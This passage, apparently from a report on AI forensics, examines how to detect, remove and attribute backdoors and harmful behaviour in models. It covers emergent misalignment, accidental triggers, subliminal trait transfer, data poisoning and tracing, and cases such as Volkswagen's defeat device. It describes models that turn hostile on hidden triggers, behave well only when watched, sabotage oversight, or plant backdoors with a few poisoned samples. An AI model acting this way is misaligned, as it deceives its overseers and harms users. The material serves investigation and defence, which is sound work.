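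Most real culprits will probably be less careful than the theorems allow. The cryptographic methods are difficult, some are impractical, and according to Kaneko, no known poisoning attack achieves cryptographic hiding. But this prediction is based on how difficult the methods are, not on a representative sample of culprits, which nobody has. Careful culprits would also be the least likely to get caught, so even a large set of solved cases would make culprits seem more careless than they are.

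A culprit can also evade a particular tool without cryptography. Scanners have failed on models trained to resist them. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers showed that a small edit to a model can plant a backdoor without retraining (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in an attack. One of the researchers said that AI agents can spot such edits when asked to look, but that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights. This is consistent with the 2022 white-box theorem, in which the dishonest trainer tampers with the random numbers at the start, so no clean original exists.

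### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The bank may care more about using its model safely than about knowing whether it contains a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a backdoor without first detecting it to washing one's hands, which does no harm if there are no germs.

The method builds on an old idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program usually adds correctly but gets some sums wrong. To add x and y, a user can pick a random number u, have the program work out x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results. The u cancels out, and the program never adds x and y directly. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer.

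The same approach works for a model that predicts a quantity from several features, if the true relationship is close to linear. To get a prediction for a particular input, the user picks random points on a line through it, runs the suspect model on those points and extrapolates from the results. Repeating this and taking the median protects against the occasional bad prediction. The user never relies on the suspect model's prediction for the input itself, so it doesn't matter if someone has tampered with that prediction.

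Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works when the true answers are close to a linear or polynomial function. A related method produces an entire clean model for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. The proofs hold however the attacker built the model, as long as it is accurate on average, which the user can check with a modest number of examples.

Cleaning a model can require a very accurate suspect model or a lot of data. To get predictions within a margin δ, the basic linear method needs a suspect model that is nearly always accurate to within δ/(20n), where n is the number of features. With 100 features, that margin is 2,000 times smaller than δ. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that for tasks with no structure to exploit, cleaning a model takes about as much data as training a new one. They call their evidence preliminary, and nothing in it suggests a way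 to clean a language model, whose task is far from linear.

Simpler ways to neutralize a backdoor can also fail. Goldwasser and colleagues considered adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that survives it. Further training may not help either. They proved that anyone can rewrite a neural network so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it unchanged. An owner who found that training had no effect on a model would at least have reason to be suspicious.

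If cleaning succeeds, the cleaned model is essentially the same whether or not the original contained a backdoor, because any difference would mean that some of the attacker's influence had survived. Examining the cleaned model therefore provides essentially no evidence about whether its maker was honest. The likelihood ratio between an honest maker and a dishonest one is about 1, as it is when scanning a model for an undetectable backdoor.

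Comparing the cleaned model with the original could give a little more information. In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, a tax authority buys a model that flags fraudulent returns with 90% accuracy, and the seller has secretly programmed it to flag certain people. If the original flags a person's return and the cleaned version doesn't, the seller may have targeted that person. But a model that nobody had tampered with would also be wrong about one return in ten at the same accuracy, so a single disagreement is weak evidence. Investigators would need a pattern, such as many disagreements about people the seller had reason to dislike, and they can only look for one if the tax authority has kept the original model.

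## The case that harmful behaviour does not show a harmful purpose

A successful search gives the investigator a harmful behaviour and perhaps the input that triggers it. These findings alone don't show that the developer intended harm. Mistakes in training can also produce hostility, hidden triggers and a model that behaves well in tests, and outsiders can plant a backdoor in an honest developer's model. An investigator therefore has to know what accidents look like before calling a behaviour deliberate.

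### Hostility learned from insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. Afterwards the model gave hostile answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues report in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated wiping out humanity. None of this was in the training data. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

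*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight questions and 6% of the time on a list of 48. The lower figure is the better guide, because Betley and colleagues had fixed the longer list in advance. They chose the eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting, as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out. The rates also depend on which language model judges the answers and on its cut-off for a bad one.

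Betley and colleagues also trained two control models. One learned from secure answers to the same requests. The other learned from the same flawed code as before, but the users now asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither model became broadly hostile. The suggested reason was that a well-meaning assistant could have written flawed code for users who asked for it for a legitimate purpose, but not for users who hadn't asked for it.

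Later results weaken that explanation. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the educational version gave hostile answers slightly more often (4.5% to 8.0%) than the insecure one (1.8% to 5.2%). Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, trained on the educational data, gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions imitated the wording of the training requests. A company that trained a model on flawed code collected for an honest security course could therefore end up with one that sometimes gives hostile answers.

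Most of these researchers set out to produce the effect, so their rates do not show how often it happens by accident. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 openly released models showed it in both training runs, and those two each had more than 200 billion parameters. Training on human-written data seems fairly safe. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that such data caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning on web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause the effect, but fine-tuning on synthetic question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents did. A developer who trains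 on machine-written data is probably at more risk of causing it by accident.

Some of these accidents are also avoidable. In five of the seven cases that Schreiber and Goldstein examined, stopping the training earlier would have prevented the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about its task. A developer who trained well past that point without checking might be negligent, which is a different accusation from building a model to cause harm.

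### Why a narrow lesson spreads

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model could already imitate. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They found ten features that strongly controlled the misalignment, and the most effective one represented a "toxic persona". Adding this feature to the original model's activations made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed their hostile behaviour. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models that the team had rewarded for bad answers.

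Nadaf found a similar structure in a model not yet fine-tuned on harmful data. Blocking the relevant directions during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding the relevant directions to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, and all the measurements come from one model.

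Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They used the original model's activations to measure how close each test question was to the training data. After fine-tuning, the model gave more hostile answers to closer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and hostility across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Changing the format of the data without changing its content cut the effect by 52.5% on average. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises another proposal, that a broad change is easier to learn in training than a narrow one. Domingues and colleagues still call the question contested.

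The dispute matters to an investigator trying to infer a developer's motive from a model's internals. If the persona account is right, the toxic feature comes from the stories and arguments in the model's original training text, and many honest models probably have one. Finding it active would then be weak evidence of what the developer wanted. If Li and colleagues are right, the pattern of hostile answers might at least help reconstruct what the developer trained the model on.

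### Triggers that nobody planted

A classifier learns whatever helps it get its training examples right. If nearly all the pictures of one class share a certain texture, for example, it may learn the texture instead of the object, and a patch of that texture can then fool it on other pictures. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for such shortcuts in 56 image and text models downloaded from the internet. They found 315, with at least one in every model, and concluded that the composition of the datasets was the main cause.

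One shortcut, a patch covering 0.9% of a picture, made an image classifier give the same wrong answer on 94% of 50,000 test pictures. A deliberately planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6%. In a model that sorted film reviews into positive and negative, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the result for 90% of the test reviews.

These results are a problem for scanners such as Neural Cleanse, which treat an unusually small trigger as a sign of tampering. Existing scanners found at most 65 of the 315 natural backdoors, and each detection could have led to a false accusation. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) raises the same concern about clean models with natural weaknesses. If a thorough search finds some trigger in every clean image model and in every tampered one, finding a trigger has a likelihood ratio of 1.

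Language models acquire accidental triggers too. Developers assemble the later stages of training from many datasets, each with its own quirks of wording and format. If the prompts in a coding dataset are unusually formal, the model may learn to answer formal questions with code. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches for such misplaced behaviours and found them in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was wrong, then gave the correct answer as 5+8=13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a harmless function for buying vouchers, apparently because of the financial vocabulary, and told the user that the request was probably illegal.

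An investigator who knew only about the voucher request might suspect that somebody had set the model up to obstruct payment software. In most experiments, the prompts that the tool had found still produced the wrong behaviour in tens of percent of answers after Murray and colleagues reworded them. For Tülu 3, a model whose developers have published its training data, the researchers could often trace the failure to a previously unnoticed pattern in that data.

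Most of these failures are just odd, but an accidental trigger can also cause the hostile behaviour seen in emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

They then mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and tested the models with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python text.

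| Model | Insecure code in the mix | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with the Python instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who ran only the standard questions would have passed all four models. The models behave like sleeper agents, although nobody chose the Python instruction as a trigger. Trying to repair a model can leave the same pattern. After the researchers trained an affected GPT-4o model on 10,000 examples of good conduct, it answered the ordinary questions almost perfectly but still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python instruction.

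Inoculation prompting is meant to make models safer, but it could look especially incriminating in court. Developers take training examples of bad behaviour and add an instruction that accounts for it, so that the model is less likely to repeat the behaviour without the instruction. Researchers have used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It reduced hostility under ordinary conditions, but the resulting models could turn hostile again under instructions as harmless as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". An investigator who found thousands of training examples with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction might mistake them for proof that the developer wanted a malicious model.

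### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up the teacher's traits from data that seems to have nothing to do with them, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

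1. Researchers instruct the teacher to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune the student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often names the cat.

The effect is much stronger when both models share an origin. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes two students trained on the same million lists of numbers from a Qwen teacher. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings, and the Llama student in a few percent. One explanation, from *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), is that the instruction pushes the teacher's activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher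 writes. A student built on the same model can predict those numbers better by learning the same push, which also gives it the preference for cats. The push is less useful to a different model for predicting the numbers.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They saw it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small addition to the weights, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student model named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with the system instruction used in its training and in 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training.

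Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since produced the effect in a small model while training all the weights. They also found some transfer, usually slight, between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures. Among students that outdid every control, the median rise in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, but 0.8 points when the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed.

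Harmful traits can pass from a teacher model to a student in the same way as a fondness for cats. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and Fan (2026) measured a 29.55% rate of malicious responses in a student trained on apparently clean data. A defence applied during training reduced the rate to 6.45%. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

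In their most important result for forensics, they gave a teacher model a backdoor by training it to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a student model on number sequences from the teacher. This training contained no names or French, yet the student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's. The backdoor also worked, a little less often, with names that the teacher had not been trained on.

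A developer could therefore inherit a backdoor from another company's model and be unable to find it by reading the training data. Searching the data for suspicious conversations worked for Lamerton and Roger's loyal models, but this data contains no conversations. The result does depend on the student and teacher sharing a base model, and on how the student was trained. It learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain much more information than the numbers alone. An investigator should ask which models wrote a suspect model's training data and whether they belong to the same family as the suspect.

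### Developers who ship somebody else's backdoor

An outsider can also corrupt a model on purpose. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report from November, warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Developers routinely download both and build on them, so a developer who uses a poisoned copy can unknowingly sell a product with a backdoor.

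Ordinary care may not catch a planted backdoor. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, an article from a security company, mentions an experiment in which about 20 poisoned samples among 450,000 were enough to plant a working backdoor in a coding model. A reviewer who read 1,000 samples at random would have about a 4% chance of seeing one. The direct edits that Microsoft's researchers demonstrated in November may be even harder to notice, since Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that they changed fewer than ten neurons.

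Outsiders can sabotage even a large company's software. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that two malicious releases of Microsoft's software for building AI agents appeared on PyPI, the main public library of Python code, and stole users' login credentials. The malicious part was conventional software and involved no model's weights, but the case is a close parallel to a sabotaged model. The package had Microsoft's name on it, and anyone who took the name as proof of who wrote the malicious code would have accused the wrong party.

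### Features that accident rarely produces

The reply is that some behaviours are too specific to be mistakes, as when Schneider and Breitinger's malicious drones pick out one shirt number. The strength of this argument depends on how much more likely design is than accident to produce the behaviour (the likelihood ratio), and therefore on how often accident would produce it. Three features seem promising as evidence of design: a precise and arbitrary trigger, a payload (the harmful act that the trigger releases) that benefits one party, and concealment during tests.

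A precise trigger that has no connection with a model's work, such as the phrase "Quartz ledger:", is harder to explain as an accident. Accidental triggers in language models usually have some connection with the training data. Questions about the sea set off the model trained on poisoned fish recipes, and a Python format set off the ones trained on insecure code. An odd trigger is not reliable evidence by itself, as the word "tomatoes" shows, but the film-review model had only two possible answers, so a flipped verdict is not a very specific response. In a language model, an accident would have to link one particular phrase to one particular harmful act. That is probably very rare, although none of these studies measured how often it happens in large clean models.

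A precise trigger is stronger evidence that harmful behaviour was planted deliberately than an imprecise trigger is that it arose by accident. The triggers that Bullwinkel and colleagues planted often worked when only a fragment of the phrase was present, so a backdoor that responds to inexact triggers could still be deliberate.

**Harm that benefits one party.** Emergent misalignment tends to cause many kinds of harm. According to Domingues and colleagues, models trained on insecure code lean towards seeking control and violating privacy, while those trained on bad advice give directly harmful recommendations. A financial assistant that steers clients towards one fraudulent product makes money for the seller, whereas nobody in particular profits when a chatbot tells its users to electrocute themselves.

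An assistant can also favour a particular company by accident, if its training data contains a lot of that company's advertising. An investigator could check this by comparing the suspect product with rivals that appear about as often in the data. If an investigator ranks 1,000 funds by how warmly the assistant recommends them, one will come first whether or not anyone paid for the position, so the evidence is much stronger if the investigator had a reason to suspect a particular fund before running the test.

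**Concealment during tests.** Good test results followed by harm in use are weak evidence that a model was designed to cause harm, because models trained on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary conversation showed the same pattern. The evidence would be stronger if the model behaved well only when it had signs that someone was checking, like the models that Kane and colleagues built to misbehave when told that nobody would review their answers. Even this could arise without a harmful purpose. Wang and colleagues found that a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, without becoming broadly misaligned. Of the three features, a payload with a clear beneficiary seems the hardest to attribute to accident, and concealment the easiest.

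Finding several features together strengthens the case, but investigators can't simply multiply the ratios. For two features A and B,

P(A and B | accident) = P(A | accident) × P(B | A, accident).

Suppose, for illustration, that one accidental case in ten has a narrow trigger and one in ten passes the standard tests. If these features were independent, one accidental case in a hundred would have both. But a model that misbehaves only on a narrow trigger will nearly always pass tests that don't include that trigger, so the true figure would be close to one in ten. An expert who multiplied the two rates would overstate the evidence for deliberate design about tenfold.

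Even a combination of features that almost never arises by accident shows only that somebody planted the behaviour, not who did. An outsider who poisoned the training data would also want a precise trigger with a profitable payload, and the developer's tests would miss it for the same reason that the investigator's do. Knowing who benefits may help to distinguish the developer from an outsider, since a developer has little reason to enrich a stranger. But a developer could have taken a bribe, and a rival could plant a bias in the developer's favour to discredit the company.

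## The case for looking outside the model: data, code, records and people

The argument for looking outside the model is that the best evidence of its purpose is what its makers did and wrote. People who build an AI system together have to buy data, rent computers and tell their colleagues what the system is for, and much of this ends up in records that investigators already know how to read. Records can also contain evidence that no scan of the model would reveal. A developer who takes a bribe leaves traces in bank accounts and messages, and a rival who sabotages a model may leave them in access logs.

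Staeves and colleagues think no existing technique can establish a model's intended purpose, but they are more confident about these records. Established techniques can show where training data came from, who was accountable for a decision and whether someone swapped the model during deployment.

They also checked their catalogue of traces against a real case, the US investigation of the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Of the 30 AI-related items they list from the public file, 26 were policies, technical documentation, audits or monitoring records, and the other four were sensor data, video and the system's outputs. The investigators determined the responsibility of both the developer and the safety driver, apparently without examining any model weights. The case shows that records can establish carelessness. But nobody suspected Uber of wanting the crash,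 and a company that means harm has more reason to keep its intentions out of its files.

Unlike a model, a record such as an email can describe a plan that nobody carried out, so an investigator still has to connect the plan to what the system did.

### What to collect, and in what order

Some evidence lasts for years, and some disappears within a second. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt the rule from ordinary computer forensics that investigators should collect the shortest-lived evidence first. They rank nine layers of an AI system from the most fleeting to the most stable.

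| Layer | What it contains | What threatens it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chip memory | Activations and other working values | The next request may overwrite it |
| 2. Context window | The full text the model received, including instructions and retrieved documents | Usually lost after the request unless someone logged it |
| 3. Network traffic | Requests and tool calls in transit | Lost unless someone was already capturing it |
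| 4. Main memory | The running state of the software around the model | Hard to interpret with current tools |
| 5. Logs | Requests, responses and routing decisions | The operator may never have switched them on |
| 6. Document store | Files the model can look up | Changes as people add and remove files |
| 7. Agent records | The agent's past actions and stored memory | Exist only if the system keeps them |
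| 8. Weights and checkpoints | The trained model and saved earlier versions | Stable, but out of reach for most outsiders |
| 9. Training data and history | The data and process that produced the model | Stable, but usually held by the original developer |

The firm using the financial assistant should save the context windows and the document store before it disputes the fine-tuning data with the provider. The fine-tuning data might turn out to be stronger evidence, but it will probably still exist next month. A saved context window could settle whether the assistant received an injected instruction just before the unauthorised transaction. Without it, the firm may never be able to confirm or rule out that explanation.

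The last two layers are often the best evidence of cause, and the provider usually holds them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the party who first suffers the harm therefore tends to have the least access to the evidence that would explain it.

Staeves and colleagues seem to recommend the opposite order, starting with documents and often leaving the model until last. The two recommendations are compatible, because theirs concerns what to study first and the other concerns what to secure first. An investigator can copy a server's memory on the first day and analyse it later, once the company's files suggest what to look for.

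Their life-cycle model, FALC, divides an AI system's history into seven stages: governance and quality assurance, data acquisition, data preparation, model development, integration into a larger product, deployment, and use. They deliberately put the stages in no fixed order, so that an investigator who thinks the crime happened during training doesn't skip the rest. Many of the traces they list could bear on purpose:

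- Correspondence with a data seller, and the payment, can show who wanted which data.
- Calls for people to label pictures can show what the buyer asked them to mark.
- Saved checkpoints can show when a behaviour first appeared.
- Hosting contracts and account keys can link a system to the people who ran it.
- The software a company sent out may differ from the software its customer received, which would suggest that somebody changed it on the way.

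Suppose police suspect that someone built a drone to attack one footballer. An order for 500 labelled photographs of her, taken from above, would be much harder to explain away than a cluster of activations in the drone's model, and it would also have a name and a date on it.

### Keeping custody of a system that changes

A court will want to know who has held a piece of evidence and what they did with it, so investigators document a chain of custody. For a file that stays the same, such as a set of weights, they can compute a hash, a short code that will almost certainly differ if anyone alters the file. If the hash still matches later, the file has almost certainly not changed since they computed it. The match can't show that this file was running on the day of the incident, unless somebody recorded a hash at the time.

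Document stores and agent memories change while the system runs, so investigators have to copy them at a recorded time, and the copy shows only their state at that time. Hosted models are harder to preserve because the provider may update or withdraw them between the incident and the investigation, as happened to the regulator in the financial case. An outsider may have only the version number that the provider reported.

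Dehghantanha and Homayoun want providers to offer a capability they describe as missing, which they call model version attestation. It would be a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model, settings, retrieved documents and surrounding software that produced it. Until providers offer it, an outsider who tests a hosted model has to assume that it is the same model that caused the harm.

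Even a perfect copy of a system may not repeat the original's behaviour, because language models usually pick each word partly at random. An investigator should save the random seed and sampling settings if they exist, run the same input many times and report how often the behaviour returns. If the assistant recommends the fraudulent fund in 3 of 100 replays, a single replay without that recommendation is almost no evidence that the assistant never makes it.

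### When the training data is the evidence

Suppose a self-driving car speeds up at a crossing and hits someone, and investigators find pictures in its training set that show people crossing the street and are labeled "accelerate". A jury could see what is wrong with those pictures without an expert's help. The labels also seem to show what somebody wanted the car to learn.

One picture like this could still be a mistake. Suppose the people labelling the data get 1 picture in 100 wrong and choose at random among five wrong labels. Out of 1,000 pictures of a certain crossing, about two would be labelled "accelerate" by accident. If 300 were, random mistakes could not explain it, though a software fault that swapped two labels might. Such a fault should have affected other crossings too, so the investigator could check those and then find out which account entered the labels.

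With millions of examples, though, somebody first has to find the bad ones. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, showed how to do this starting from a single wrong answer. Their investigator has the model, all of its training data and the input that caused the incident. The method works by clearing the innocent:

1. Estimate how each training example affected the model's weights, and sort the examples into groups by that effect.
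2. Make the model unlearn one group, which is much quicker than retraining it from scratch.
3. Give it the input from the incident again. If the model still gives the wrong answer with at least as much confidence, that group was not responsible, so discard it.
4. Regroup the remaining examples and repeat until no more groups can go.

Step 3 uses the loss ℓ, which is low when the model confidently gives the same wrong answer as in the incident. A group D is innocent if

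ℓ(model without D) ≤ ℓ(original model).

In one set of tests on an image classifier, the loss averaged 0.09 before unlearning. It fell to 0.02 when the model unlearned a group of clean training examples and rose to 6.91 when it unlearned a poisoned group, so the two were easy to tell apart. Across image and malware classifiers, at least 98.4% of the examples the method flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples.

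The method can also help an investigator choose between explanations for an error. If the error came from trickery or an ordinary mistake, unlearning any large part of the data tends to affect the error, so the first round rules out none of the data. Shan and colleagues tested the tool on four kinds of trickery and on ordinary mistakes, with 100 examples of each for every task, and it never wrongly identified the data as the cause.

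A poisoner can try to make the bad examples resemble normal ones, but in a face-recognition test this cut the attack's success rate from over 99% to 28.3%, while the tracing stayed above 95% on both measures. Similarly, under Kaneko's theorem, a poisoner's trigger rule is either learnable by the investigator or useless to the attacker.

Results on small classifiers did not carry over to models that write code. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) adapted the 2021 method as a baseline, which missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned files. The paper's own tool, CodeTracer, missed at most 3%. It has a language model describe what is unsafe about the reported code, retrieves the 500 training files most similar to it, and asks the language model whether each file does the same unsafe thing. The search costs about 33 cents per incident. When Gao and colleagues removed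 the files CodeTracer had identified, the attack succeeded at most 3% of the time.

The false alarms deserve more attention than the paper gives them. In one test, CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 of 80,000 clean files, which the paper reports as a rate of 0.00. But there were only 20 poisoned files to find, so about two of every three files it flagged were clean. This is probably because the tool looks for a kind of unsafe code that honest programmers also write. Those errors are acceptable if a company wants to clean its data, but the results would be a bad basis for accusing the people who wrote all 60 flagged files.

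CodeTracer also relies on the harmful output looking like the data that caused it, which isn't always the case. A model trained on insecure code can end up telling its users that AI should rule humans, and no search for similar text would connect the two. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) instead compares gradients to test whether training on a given example would push the model in the same direction as training on its hostile answers. In randomly chosen pairs of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one matched more closely 86.5% of the time for a model from the Mistral family and 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model, when guessing would give 50%. Such a method could support a claim that one dataset contributed to the hostility, but for Qwen it could hardly support a claim about any single file.

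Even perfect tracing leads only to a piece of data, and investigators need reliable records of who supplied it to identify a person. Some organisations train a shared model without pooling their data, each sending in updates computed from its own. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to trace poisoned updates to the participants who sent them. According to Gao and colleagues, such methods typically assume that somebody stored the updates during training.

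Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could also frame an innocent supplier by constructing an incident that the tool wrongly traces to that supplier's data. They want a human to confirm the result before anyone acts on it. CodeTracer has the same problem because it relies on people to report bad code truthfully.

All of this requires the training data, which the developer may refuse to hand over or may have deleted. FALC does not cover deliberate destruction, although Staeves and colleagues mention deletion logs and certificates of destruction as possible traces. They also note that a company that sold or bought data is seldom the only one with a copy. Labelling services, data brokers, hosting companies and old backups are worth checking for other copies.

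Investigators who have the training data may still fail to spot what is harmful in it. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) reports that Claude, when told to write training data that would make a small model misaligned, eventually produced data that passed a safety screen, mostly by using fiction and role-play. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that poisoned examples with little or no effect alone can plant a backdoor when combined with clean examples of the same kind. An investigator who tested only the suspicious examples might therefore wrongly clear them.

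### Reviving a model after a failure

Investigators sometimes have no model file to examine. If a self-driving car keeps learning after it leaves the factory, the version of the model that was running when it crashed exists only in that car. AI Psychiatry, a tool from Georgia Tech, rebuilds such a model from a copy of the machine's memory.

The model is hard to recover because its parts are scattered. Main memory contains a description of the network's structure, while the graphics chip often holds the weights, packed end to end with nothing to mark where one table of numbers stops and the next begins. The tool first finds the model's top-level object in main memory and follows its links to each layer. It notes the name and shape of every table the layer needs and uses these to locate the right numbers on the chip. It then reassembles the network on a laboratory computer.

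Oygenblik and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a car that misreads a traffic sign and crashes. They slowly poisoned sign-recognition models during continued training. They then compared an investigator who could only send pictures to the model in the car with one who recovered the model and ran the Neural Cleanse scanner on it.

| | Testing the model from outside | Recovering and scanning it |
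|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models detected | None | All |
| Time taken by the test | About two days | About an hour and a half |
| False alarms | None | Four innocent classes, all in poisoned models |

The recovery can take several more hours, but it gives the second investigator an approximate picture of the trigger, which she can compare with the signs near the crash. If one sign has a matching sticker, she can show a jury that a photograph of that sign makes the recovered model fail. The police can also try to trace the sticker to whoever made it or put it there.

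Recovering a model at several points during training could show when someone tampered with it. In another test, Oygenblik and colleagues copied the memory every five minutes while a model was training. The trigger almost never worked in the first four copies. In the fifth, taken after the poisoning began, it worked 97.9% of the time, and it still worked after the training data was clean again. An investigator with a few old backups could similarly narrow down when the tampering happened, then check who had access to the data during that period.

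The tool needs a complete memory image, so it can't help if the car has lost power or burned. It also can't help with systems that keep their models in protected memory that investigators can't copy. The largest model in the tests had about 95 million parameters, whereas language models commonly have billions. Oygenblik and Saltaformaggio write in *Forensics Tool ‘Reanimates’ the ‘Brains’ of AIs That Fail*, an article for general readers, that 24 of the 30 test models contained backdoors. They also write that if the tool finds no vulnerability, investigators can rule out the AI and look for other causes, such as a faulty camera. That goes too far, because a clean result depends on the scanner used on the revived model, and scanners miss some vulnerabilities.

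### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-documented case of a product built to behave well only during tests, although they contained no neural network of the kind discussed here. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove two of the cars on ordinary roads and measured nitrogen oxide emissions of roughly 5 to 35 times the US limit. The same models had passed in the laboratory. After the results were published in 2014, Volkswagen gave regulators innocent technical explanations for more than a year. It admitted the deception in September 2015, while regulators were refusing to certify its next year's models without an adequate explanation.

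In *How They Did It*, Contag and colleagues (2017) later worked out what the engine software did. It compared the distance the car had covered since starting with stored curves that matched the official test drives. The engine ran in a cleaner mode as long as the car stayed close to a curve, and the emission controls weakened when it strayed. The researchers examined about 900 versions of the software and found a potential defeat device in more than 400 of them, spanning eight years.

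Finding the timetable of a government test in an engine controller is powerful evidence of intent, because nobody stores it there by accident. Cars sometimes have good reasons to detect a test stand, such as switching off stability control when only two wheels are turning, so the detection alone would prove little. The software was incriminating because it used the result to change the emissions.

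The code provided less evidence about the people involved. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that the supplier, Bosch, had written the function and that Volkswagen had switched it on, but this does not establish what anyone at either company knew. The technical documents described the function as related to engine acoustics, so an investigator who trusted that description would have looked no further.

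The rest came from records and confessions. In the statement of facts accompanying its 2017 guilty plea in the United States, Volkswagen agreed that supervisors had realised in 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that would meet the new US limits and still sell well, and had decided to cheat. When some cars later developed faults, engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road. The engineers improved the software's ability to detect tests by having it check whether anyone was turning the steering wheel, and customers were told that the update would make their cars run better. James Liang, an engineer, had pleaded guilty in 2016 and admitted helping to design the software.

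According to the same statement, about 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi also tried to destroy the evidence, deleting thousands of documents as the investigation approached. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice for the deletions, among other charges.

The comparison with AI is limited because Contag and colleagues could read the stored curves and follow the instructions that used them. If Volkswagen had trained a neural network to control the engine, it might have learned to recognise test conditions without anyone writing a function for that. It might even have learned this by accident, if the training rewarded clean results only on the test stand. The 2006 decision would then have been even more important as evidence, because there would have been no incriminating code to read.

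### Grok's altered instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into its replies on the social network X, including to posts about unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that someone had bypassed its normal review and made an unauthorised change to the instructions Grok receives with every request on X, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company promised stricter checks, round-the-clock monitoring and publication of the instructions.

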